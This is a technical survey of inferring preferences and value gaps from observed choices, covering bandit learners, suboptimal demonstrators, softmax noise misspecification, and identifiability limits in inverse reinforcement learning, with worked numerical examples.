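Suppose a learner chooses between two options over 10,000 rounds. If the gap in value between them is 0.5, the learner drops the worse option after about 295 tries. If the gap is 0.25, it takes about 1,179. An observer who counts 295 tries can put that number into the formula and recover the gap of 0.5.

Another common rule is the upper confidence bound. The learner adds the margin to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. Because this learner never abandons the worse option for good, the observer finds the last time it tried that option and then went back to the better one. The worse option had the higher total just before the switch and the better one just after it, so the two totals must have been nearly equal. The gap between the averages is then about the difference between the margins. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000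 rounds, the learner tries the worse option about 62 times. The margins near the end are about 0.545 for the worse option and 0.043 for the better one, which gives an estimate of 0.50.

### Learners who reveal only the order

These estimates work only if the learner's behaviour depends on the gap. An explore-then-commit learner picks at random for a fixed period and then stays with whichever option did best. With 10,000 rounds, one version explores for about 464 of them, so it tries the worse of two options about 232 times whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.25. It learns well by the usual standard, because its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the observer finds out only which option it settled on.

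The observer must also know the learner's rule to estimate the gap from the number of tries. For many good learners, that number is roughly a constant times log T/Δ², but the constant depends on the rule, and Guo and colleagues note that it can also differ between options. In the examples above, the same gap of 0.5 led to 295 tries under one rule and 62 under the other. An observer who applied the elimination formula to the 62 tries would estimate a gap of 1.09, more than double the true one, and a longer record would not correct the mistake. The observer can still rank the options from counts alone, because the learner tries worse ones less often.

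If the observer knows the form of the margins but not the constant in front of them, all its estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, so it can still tell that one option is twice as far behind the best as another. The same is true when the demonstrator is softmax and the observer doesn't know β.

### Regret and accuracy

However clever the method, the observer cannot learn more about an option's payoff than the learner's own tries contain. Guo and colleagues prove this for options that pay 0 or 1 and have averages between 0.25 and 0.75. If n is the expected number of times the learner tries a worse option, the expected error in the estimate of its payoff is at least

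$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\,1\right)$$

The proof compares two problems that differ only in this option's average payoff, by a small amount e. If e is small, someone using the record to tell which problem the learner faced will often be wrong, even if they can see every payoff. Guo and colleagues show that in at least one of the two problems the error is at least (e/2)(1 − e√(8n/3)). Choosing e = 0.31/√n makes the bracket about one half, so the error is at least about 0.077/√n, which they round down to 1/(16√n).

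The result must refer to the worse of two problems, because an observer who always guesses 0.4 is exactly right when the answer is 0.4. It is also a poor estimate of the actual error. For 100 tries it gives 0.006, while the learner itself would know the payoff only to within about 0.05. The result is useful for the rate it gives, which is that halving the error takes four times as many tries. The estimators for the two rules above achieve this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

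With two options, regret is nΔ, so n is the regret divided by Δ and the lowest possible error is proportional to √(Δ/regret). A learner who makes fewer costly mistakes leaves a less informative record. Guo and colleagues vary this with a parameter α, which widens the learner's margins so that it explores for longer. At α = 0 the margins are the standard ones. For a gap of 0.5, 10,000 rounds and payoffs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas give approximately:

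| Learner | Tries of the worse option | Regret | Observer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, α = 0 | 62 | 31 | 0.064 |
| Elimination, α = 0 | 295 | 147 | 0.041 |
| Elimination, α = 0.15 | 636 | 318 | 0.028 |
| Elimination, α = 0.25 | 1,152 | 576 | 0.021 |

Learners have one advantage over softmax demonstrators, whose noise is suited to estimating gaps of only one size. An eliminating learner tries an option a number of times proportional to 1/Δ², so it tries options with smaller gaps more often. The observer's error is about 8% of the gap in the second row, and it would also be about 8% for a gap of 0.25.

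This percentage error hardly improves with time, because an efficient learner tries a worse option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Making the record 10,000 times longer doubles the logarithm and cuts the error from about 8% to 6%. To get much better accuracy, an observer needs many learners or one that explores more than is efficient.

Simulations by Guo and colleagues agree with the theory. The team ran an upper-confidence-bound learner 100 times on two options with average payoffs of 1 and 0.5. The learner with α = 0.25 had more regret than the one with α = 0.15, and its choices gave more accurate estimates. When the team plotted squared error against regret, the results for both learners fell on one line, and the squared error halved each time regret doubled. With four options, the worst was the hardest to estimate in absolute terms because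 the learner tried it least.

They also tested the method on battery charging. Engineers look for the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest, and often use a bandit rule to decide which protocol to test next. An observer could use a record of those decisions to estimate how good the rejected protocols were without repeating the experiment. In simulations based on laboratory data and a physical model, the estimates for 20 protocols improved as the record grew longer. The observer can know the rule in this setting because an engineer programmed it. Guo and colleagues point out that people randomise their choices, but they leave learners who do so for future work.

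### What the learner believes

Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back. Their choices then show what they believe about the restaurant, which may be wrong. Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the believed gap, which is the difference between the learner's current estimates of two options, rather than the true gap. They argue that without further information, a learner's actions can reveal only their beliefs.

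They study learners who choose at random in a way that reflects their uncertainty. The best-known method is Thompson sampling. The learner holds a probability distribution for each option's average payoff, draws one number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. That probability has no simple formula, so Petriconi and colleagues work with a family of learners that approximate it:

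$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here q is the probability of choosing option a, μ is the learner's estimate of its payoff, and σ is the learner's uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, like the cumulative normal curve. The threshold κ is the same for all options and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The observer works backwards from the choice probabilities:

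1. Apply the inverse of v to each probability, which gives (μ − κ)/σ.
2. Multiply by σ to get μ − κ.
3. Subtract the result for one option from the result for another. The threshold cancels, just as the sum Z(s) cancels in the log-ratio.

For two options a and b, this gives

$$\mu_b-\mu_a = \sigma_b\,v^{-1}(q_b)-\sigma_a\,v^{-1}(q_a)$$

For the second step, the observer can calculate σ without seeing the learner's beliefs if payoffs are normally distributed and the learner updates by Bayes' rule. The learner's uncertainty then depends only on its initial uncertainty, how much payoffs vary, and how often it has tried each option. The observer can count the tries, but it has to know the other two.

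Suppose both of those variances are 1, v is the cumulative normal curve, and the learner has tried b 24 times and a 3 times. Then σ is 1/√25 = 0.2 for b and 1/√4 = 0.5 for a. If the learner now picks b 80% of the time, v⁻¹ gives 0.84 for b and −0.84 for a, so the believed gap is 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.59. After 99 tries of b and 24 of a, the same 80% would imply a gap of only 0.25, because a more certain learner needs a smaller gap to pick b this often. An observer who assumed a softmax rule with a constant β would infer the same gap in both cases.

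### Stable estimates from fewer rounds

This inversion works well while the learner is still undecided. It becomes less reliable once the learner has nearly settled on one option, because many different believed gaps then lead to almost the same behaviour. If the true probability is 20%, an error of one percentage point in the observer's estimate changes v⁻¹ by about 0.04. At 2%, the same error can change v⁻¹ by 0.27. At 1%, an estimate that is one point too low becomes zero, where v⁻¹ is minus infinity.

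Petriconi and colleagues require both actions to have a minimum probability, which limits how much errors in the probabilities are amplified. They use only rounds in which the learner departs from its most frequent choice, and compare the option it picks with that choice. Raising the minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use.

The observer must also estimate the probabilities themselves, although a learner who updates its beliefs after every round never chooses twice from quite the same distribution. The simplest remedy is a learner that updates only at the end of a batch, because the frequencies within a batch then estimate one fixed set of probabilities. For four options and 20,000 rounds, the theory gives these limits on the error, which hold for all options and batches together with 95% confidence:

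| Rounds per batch | Largest error in a probability | Minimum probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.4 points | 19% |
| 1,000 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4.3 points | 9% |

Larger batches help the observer but slow the learner down, since it has to wait longer to act on what it has seen. In 100 simulated runs with four options, larger batches made the estimated probabilities more accurate and a higher minimum made the inversion more stable, as the theory predicts. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from a learner's most recent 20, 50 or 100 choices, which requires no batches. The errors generally shrank as the learner settled, but the researchers have no guarantee for this method.

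They also applied the inversion to Thompson sampling and two other learning rules outside their family. They gave the observer the exact probabilities, so the test isolated the effect of using the wrong rule from the difficulty of estimating from counts. When they used one S-shaped function to invert choices made with another, the errors stayed limited.

The headline measure can improve even when the estimates are not getting more accurate. It multiplies the average error on the usable rounds by the share of rounds that are usable. As the learner settles on one option, that share falls towards zero, and the measure falls with it. In the simulations, the average error on usable rounds levelled off, but the combined measure kept improving because there were fewer gaps to estimate.

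### Believed gaps and true gaps

An observer who recovers a believed gap exactly may still know little about the true gap. In the example with 24 and 3 tries, the believed gap is 0.59, but the learner's uncertainty about that gap, √(0.2² + 0.5²), is 0.54.

This example is typical. With the normal curve and a minimum probability of 20%, a usable believed gap is at most 0.84 times the sum of the two uncertainties. If the learner's beliefs about the options are independent, its uncertainty about the gap is at least 0.71 times the same sum. So whenever the observer can infer a believed gap, the learner's uncertainty about it is at least 84% as large as the gap itself. With the 40% minimum probability that Petriconi and colleagues use in one simulation, this lower bound rises to nearly three times the gap. Averaging over rounds helps little, because each belief is based mostly on the same payoffs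 as the one before.

Believed gaps are suited to predicting the learner's next choice or understanding its mistakes. Guo and colleagues' method is better for estimating true gaps. It uses the point at which the learner has gathered enough evidence to give up on an option.

### A limit on what a weaker driver loses

Some demonstrators have stopped learning but differ in skill. A racing team, for example, can watch professionals, test drivers and juniors on the same track. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) ask what the weaker drivers add when the team can already watch an optimal one. They assume no noise model, and the observer only needs to know, for each weaker driver, an upper bound ξ on how far the driver's total reward from any state falls below the optimal driver's.

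In one example, an optimal driver and a weaker driver choose between two actions. The optimal driver always takes the first, the weaker driver always takes the second, and both act identically afterwards. The optimal driver's choice shows that the first action is worth at least as much as the second. The weaker driver's whole loss comes from this decision, so the gap in value between the actions is at most ξ, the bound on that loss. If ξ is 0.2, the gap lies between 0 and 0.2.

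The weaker driver must behave differently from the optimal one, or the observer learns nothing new. The bound ξ must also be less than 1 to rule anything out, because rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1.

In longer tasks the weaker driver may make several mistakes, and their discounted costs add up. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the weaker driver takes action a in state s, d(s) the discounted number of times the driver visits that state, and Δ(s,a) the gap between the best action and a. Summing over the actions that the optimal driver never takes gives

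$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\Delta(s,a)\;\le\;\xi$$

No term in the sum is negative, so each is at most ξ. The bound holds from every starting state, including s, where d(s) is at least 1, so Δ(s,a) can't exceed ξ/π(a | s). The gap is at most ξ if the weaker driver always takes the action, 2ξ if the driver takes it half the time, and 10ξ if the driver takes it one time in ten. The bound allows a rare mistake to have a large value gap, whereas the softmax rule assumes that it does.

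The observer still gets only an upper limit on the gap. A gap of 0.01 fits the weaker driver's choices as well as a gap of 0.2, so those choices can show that a preference is small but never that it is large. Using weaker drivers can also require more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that finding the feasible reward set is never easier with them than with the optimal driver alone, and it can be much harder if they take some actions rarely, because the observer also has to estimate the probabilities of their actions.

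### No optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal driver. They describe each demonstrator's behaviour by an occupancy, a list d of the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. The demonstrator's total reward is then r·d, the sum of each reward times its share. If demonstrator k falls at most ε_k short of the best possible total, the reward must satisfy

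$$\max_{d'}\; r\cdot d' \;-\; r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k$$

where d′ ranges over every occupancy the environment allows. The observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. It also fixes the scale, since shrinking every reward would shrink every shortfall. In their theory, rewards are never negative and add up to one.

A simpler example shows how several people's mistakes can together reveal the exact sizes of value gaps. Suppose a journey passes three junctions, each with a shortcut worth 1 more than the long way round. Three drivers each miss a different shortcut and take the other two. The observer knows that no driver loses more than 1, and fixes the scale by requiring the sizes of the three gaps to add up to 3, so each gap must be exactly 1.

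If all three shortcuts are good, each driver loses exactly the gap at the junction where they go the long way. No gap can then exceed 1, and the gaps add up to 3, so each must be 1.

The alternatives all violate the bounds. If the first shortcut were worse than the long way by x, the two drivers who take it, each of whom also misses a good shortcut, would together lose 3 + x, but the bounds allow them only 2. If two shortcuts were bad, the driver who takes both and misses the good one would lose 3. If all three were bad, the drivers would lose 6 between them, but the bounds allow only 3. The observer therefore recovers every gap without seeing anyone make the whole journey correctly.

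### When the bounds are enough

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the feasible set, provided the stated bounds are true. Kim and colleagues prove that it removes at least one exactly when some reward in the current set would give the new demonstrator a shortfall larger than its bound. They also prove two theorems about how close the set comes to the rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal, measuring closeness by that behaviour's largest shortfall under any reward still in the set.

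The first theorem covers demonstrators who are close to optimal. The largest shortfall is at most the distance between the demonstrator's occupancy and the optimal one, plus the demonstrator's bound. A demonstrator who spends 5% of the time on the wrong actions has a distance of 0.10, because the 5% counts twice, once as time missing from the right actions and once as time added to the wrong ones. With a bound of 0.01, the largest shortfall is at most 0.11. The observer can also use a weighted average of several demonstrators if that gives a smaller total.

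No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal for the second theorem. Call a reward wrong if the optimal behaviour falls short under it by more than a small amount δ. For every wrong reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator and a correct reward that meet two conditions:

- Under the correct reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its bound.
- The optimal behaviour's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one.

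The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is this lead plus the shortfall of the optimal behaviour. The lead is more than ε_k − δ and the optimal behaviour's shortfall is more than δ, so their sum exceeds ε_k. The observer can therefore discard the wrong reward. This is why the theorem requires nearly tight bounds and demonstrators who together cover the whole task.

### Why fitting the likelihood failed

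Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely under a softmax-type model. They used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which teleports the demonstrator from one square to another. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there. The score is the shortfall of the optimal behaviour under the recovered reward, so lower is better:

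| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal more than the last | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one portal more than the last | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, each portal is familiar to exactly one of the 20 demonstrators, so when a portal is worth using, the other 19 walk past it. A method that fits the likelihood assigns higher value to more frequent behaviour, so it counts this as strong evidence against the portal. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind strengthens the evidence for this wrong conclusion.

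In the three-junction example, suppose 100 drivers miss the first shortcut, one misses the second and one misses the third. Only 2 of the 102 drivers take the first shortcut, so an observer who pooled their choices and assumed a softmax rule with β = 1 would conclude that the long way is better by 3.9. But the feasible set doesn't change, because 99 of the 100 drivers who miss the first shortcut only repeat a condition the observer already has.

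Giving better demonstrators a higher β wouldn't have helped the maximum-entropy method when each demonstrator knew a different portal, because they were about equally skilled. Kim and colleagues also prove that, for some data sets, the first theorem's limit is arbitrarily small while the behaviour that is optimal under the maximum-entropy reward still falls short by a constant amount. They prove the same for a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators.

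The language-model test has the same structure. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score answers to arithmetic problems, where a correct answer is a chain of calls to five tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues then checked how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with a small error. With the feasible-set method, it did so 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. With maximum entropy, the figure was 32.3%, below the 50% that a model with no preferences would get. When all five demonstrators are included, four of them handle any given tool wrongly, so the model trained with maximum entropy had learned to favour their mistakes.

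Neither test measures how well the method recovers the size of preferences. The language-model test checks only the order of two answers. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, so it always remains in the feasible set, and its grid score would be a perfect zero. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse baseline, such as random behaviour. Some of the resulting gaps come from this rule, as with Ng and Russell's similar rule.

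### The price is knowing the bounds

In the three-junction example, each driver really does lose 1. The conclusion depends heavily on the bound the observer assumes:

| Assumed bound for each driver | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none |
| 1 | every shortcut is better by exactly 1 |
| 1.5 | every gap can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5 |
| 2 | also a reward under which all three shortcuts are mistakes |

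A bound that is 50% too generous removes nearly all the information about the size of preferences, and one that is twice as generous as it should be leaves the observer unsure whether the shortcuts are good or bad. A bound that is too strict is easy to notice in this example because no reward fits, but with fewer or less varied drivers it could rule out the true reward and leave a false one.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results on separate data, which requires some independent way to recognise good results. In the grid experiments, they gave every demonstrator the same bound of 0.1, even when one knew a single portal and another knew all 20. The experiments therefore show that the method can work with a rough shared bound, but they don't test whether anyone can judge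 how much each demonstrator loses.

The bounds also have to be in units of the reward the observer is trying to recover. A racing team can measure how many seconds a junior driver loses per lap, but if the drivers also care about safety or tyre wear, that measurement doesn't bound how far the junior falls short of what the drivers value. The bounds set the scale of the value gaps here, as β does in the softmax method. In the three-junction example, the observer could find that each gap was 1 only because it had already been told that each driver loses at most 1.

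## When the noise model is wrong

Assuming softmax choice means assuming a curve that turns value gaps into choice frequencies. The observer then doesn't need to know how much anyone loses, but the size of every recovered gap depends partly on that curve.

### The same frequencies, different gaps

Suppose a demonstrator picks A over B 70% of the time and A over C 99% of the time. Under the softmax rule, the log-ratios are 0.85 and 4.60, so the value gap between A and C is 5.4 times the gap between A and B. If the noise is normally distributed, the observer has to use the inverse of the cumulative normal curve instead. This gives 0.52 and 2.33, a ratio of 4.4. Large errors are rarer under normal noise, so a smaller relative gap explains an error rate of 1%.

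| Assumed noise | A–C gap as a multiple of the A–B gap | How far B lies along the way from C to A |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.4 | 77% |
| Softmax | 5.4 | 82% |
| Softmax, plus 1% random choices | 6.2 | 84% |
| Softmax, plus 2% random choices | no upper limit | up to 100% |

In the last row, random picks alone produce the 1% of errors between A and C, so the gap could be arbitrarily large.

The differences can change a decision. If the observer must choose between B and a gamble that gives A with 80% probability and C otherwise, B is better under softmax noise and the gamble is better under normal noise.

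The two curves differ most when errors are very rare. For frequencies of 70% and 90%, the ratio of the inferred value gaps is 2.6 under softmax noise and 2.4 under normal noise. For 70% and 99.99%, the ratios are 10.9 and 7.1.

Measuring a large gap in steps, as described earlier, largely avoids this problem. Suppose four steps separate the best option from the worst, and the demonstrator picks the better of two neighbouring options 85% of the time at every step. If choice frequency depends only on the value gap, the steps are equal and the whole gap is four times one step, whatever the shape of the curve relating the two.

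### A few random choices

Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax rule but picks at random 2% of the time, and the observer doesn't know about these trembles. If the true βΔ is 8, softmax errors occur about once in 3,000 choices. Trembles raise the error rate to 1.03%, so the observer measures a log-ratio of about 4.6 instead of 8.

The observer estimates a smaller gap of βΔ = 2.4 as 2.3, which is nearly correct. The larger gap is 3.3 times the smaller one but appears only twice as large. More data does not correct this error. After 100,000 choices, the observer's 95% interval for the larger gap runs from 4.5 to 4.6, far below the true value.

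An observer who knows the tremble rate exactly can correct for trembles by subtracting the errors they cause. At large gaps, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed rate. If the true rate is 2% and the true gap is 8, an observer who assumes 1.8% estimates a gap of 6.6. If the observer assumes 2.1%, trembles alone would cause more errors than the demonstrator makes, so no gap fits the data.

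### The wrong β

A wrong β rescales all of one person's gaps by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sequences of choices.

Assuming the wrong β can reverse a comparison between people. Suppose two passengers both prefer the window seat to the aisle seat. The first values the difference at 2 and has a β of 1, so he picks the window 88% of the time. The second values it at 3 but chooses more carelessly, with a β of 0.5, so she picks the window 82% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both would estimate gaps of 2 and 1.5, and would give the window seat to the first passenger, who cares less about it.

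The same problem arises when one person takes more care over some decisions than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with this by giving each feature of a task its own β. The robot assigns a low β to features the person seems to have overlooked in the first demonstrations, and uses different values for the later demonstrations it requests. The researchers tuned the two levels on simulated feedback, so they don't measure how attentive people are.

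*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that when language models are trained on human comparisons, a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, even if a systematic bias caused it. It proposes varying β so that less reliable comparisons count for less, which requires some way to tell which comparisons are biased.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

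*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the noise model and the reward cannot both be learned from the same choices without further assumptions, even if the observer knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every situation.

A planner is whatever turns a reward into behaviour. The softmax rule with β = 1 is one planner, and the softmax rule with β = −1, which favours worse actions, is another. A demonstrator who picks A over B 88% of the time may value A at 2 more than B and have a β of 1, or value B at 2 more than A and have a β of −1. The demonstrator may also have no preference and pick A 88% of the time out of habit.

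For any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Earlier sources of ambiguity, such as potential shaping, shrink when the observer sees the demonstrator in more environments, but this ambiguity may not.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running such a program produces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

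- The demonstrator wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and product. The claim about length is a conjecture, supported by the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

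Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, we could not use simplicity to distinguish it from one in which the person has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable programming language can express the simple operations behind their absurd explanations in a few symbols, although someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, because program length depends on the language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. Nor does limiting the complexity of the reward or the planner separately, since a reward of zero and a planner that maximises immediate reward are both about as simple as possible.

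They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume she then pursues the same goal sensibly.

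Few people would take the mirror image seriously as an account of human behaviour. We can reasonably assume that people usually choose what they prefer, and this is enough to infer which of two options they prefer. Inferring the size of the value gap requires further assumptions, because many curves relating the gap to choice frequency are consistent with the first assumption.

### Where the missing assumptions can come from

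Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about people's rewards and planners, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions define what counts as approximately rational.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses several ways to supply them. One is to build a long list of known biases into the model. Another is to learn the biases together with the preferences. The paper favours treating many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited thinking time, which gives the observer a reason to put more weight on decisions made after longer deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that explains biases as good solutions in our ancestral environment, but they objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

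Learning the biases is difficult without prior knowledge, according to a 2019 study that tried it using demonstrations from similar tasks (cited in Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*). Partial knowledge can help, as when Chan and colleagues' observer knew the type of bias but not its strength.

A more direct solution is to calibrate the model on a known reward, as described earlier for β. The observer must still assume that people pursue an assigned reward in the same way as their own.

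### Fitting β to known rewards

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues test this approach on a grid of 100 squares in four colours. Each colour carries a reward, and the observer considers 1,000 candidate rewards. A simulated person gives feedback by walking across the grid, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. The observer first estimates β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards. It then uses this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

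When the simulated person followed the softmax rule, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β. An observer who assumed β = 1 did much worse if the person was noisier than that.

Overestimating β makes the observer treat mistakes as stronger evidence about the reward than they are. Suppose a person makes a mistake that loses 2 units of value. An observer who assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of at most 13.5% under the true reward. If the observer assumes β = 5, the probability is at most 0.005%. The observer then prefers almost any reward that makes the choice correct.

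The earlier point that a wrong β only rescales the reward assumes that the reward's overall size can vary. Ghosal and colleagues fix that size, so the observer can't explain frequent mistakes by shrinking all the gaps and has to change their proportions instead. With only five pieces of feedback, a single mistake can also have a large effect.

They recommend erring on the low side when choosing β. In support, they offer a proof that if the person is optimal, the true reward is among those that make the choices most likely, whatever β the observer assumes. This isn't true in general. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B and the person picks A. At any positive β, a reward that makes A better by 1 gives that choice a higher probability than the true reward does.

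Their simulations support a narrower version of the advice. When the observer underestimated β, the inferred reward still led to good behaviour, but its reward values were further from the true ones. A low β is therefore safe for getting a robot to act well in this setting, but not for estimating the size of value gaps.

### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases as well as softmax noise. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted, or when they cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. It made no difference when people were optimistic about their chances. The researchers also combined the first two biases and measured regret, here the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the observer misses:

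| What the observer assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 0.37 |
| Softmax with fitted β | 0.11 |
| The exact biases | 0.05 |

The standard errors are between 0.08 and 0.12, so the last two results are too close to tell apart. The fitted β keeps the observer from inferring too much from biased choices, although it doesn't describe either bias.

Seven people took part in a user study on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

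For demonstrations, fitting β gave better results than assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for next (p = 0.0001). An observer who knows that someone's demonstrations are poor can ask for comparisons instead. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these results are weak evidence about people in general.

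Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally noisy in both tasks. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a diner likes spicy food. The menu has one very hot dish, one very bland dish, ten fairly hot dishes and ten fairly bland ones. To someone who likes spice, each dish of these types is worth 2, −2, 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, and the signs are reversed for someone who doesn't.

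A spice-lover with a β of 1 who can order anything picks one of the 20 moderate dishes 75% of the time, because there are so many of them. Ordering a fairly hot dish multiplies the odds that the diner likes spice by only 2.7, while ordering the very hot one multiplies them by 55. If the observer offers only the two extreme dishes, every choice shifts the odds by a factor of 55. At β = 5, the diner orders the very hot dish from the full menu more than 99% of the time, so restricting the menu gains little. A free choice also has an advantage when the observer doesn't know what to ask about, because a choice between two dishes that differ only in spiciness reveals little about someone who cares only about price.

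### Which deviations are harmless

Fitting β reduces misspecification but can't remove it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and later work, Skalse and Abate ask which departures from the assumed model leave the inferred reward usable, and the answer depends on what the reward is used for.

The softmax model can still identify the best action in each state when it gets the noise wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward has the right best actions whenever, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. This covers trembles, normal noise and a wrong β. The condition fails for someone who puts off an important task on most days, because their most frequent action is not the best one.

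The standard is much stricter if the reward must rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones. The demonstrator must then follow a softmax policy, and the observer may be wrong only about β. The true β may depend on the demonstrator's reward as a whole, but it must be the same in every state, which rules out a demonstrator who takes more care over some decisions than others.

Even a slightly wrong ranking fails this test. To measure the size of errors, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that ranges from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They find that even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

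For example, a demonstrator can stop, which is worth 0, or go on, which gives a reward of −90.5 now and 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, going on is worth −0.5, so a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 stops 62% of the time. An observer who knows about the 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers an immediate reward of −89.5. At the demonstrator's real discount factor, that reward would make going on worth +0.5, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor has reversed the preference.

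An observer who keeps using 0.89 would still predict these choices correctly. The error shows up when the observer corrects the discount factor or applies the inferred cost elsewhere. The example also depends on two large amounts that nearly cancel. If going on returned 1 instead of 100, the same mistake would shift the inferred cost by only 0.01.

Wrong assumptions about other people can have similar effects. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in repeated games, the value of an action depends on what a player expects the partner to do, so that value can change even when the player's preferences don't.

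Small changes in the observed frequencies can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. If A is worth 0.001 more than B and β is 1, the demonstrator picks A 50.025% of the time. If B is worth 0.001 more, the share is 49.975%. A shift of 0.05 percentage points can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns only rewards this close to indifference, which are unlikely to occur. Such an error also does little harm, because the demonstrator hardly cares which option it gets.

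### A more hopeful result

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. For any set of recorded choices from a continuous range of actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed one but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because it departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions and is much less likely to take actions that differ only slightly from them.

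They then prove that under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and true behaviour, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the reward changes. A better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. They report that small model errors did not cause large reward errors in grid worlds or in a lunar landing game, including with a bias they derived from human demonstrations.

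For a softmax choice between two actions, c is the smallest value of the Fisher information, β²p(1 − p), over the gaps the observer considers possible. With β = 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 26 if gaps can be as large as 2.4. It rises to about 44,000 if they can be as large as 10, which makes the guarantee almost useless. A demonstrator who trembles doesn't meet the condition, because the logarithm of the error rate levels off as the gap grows.

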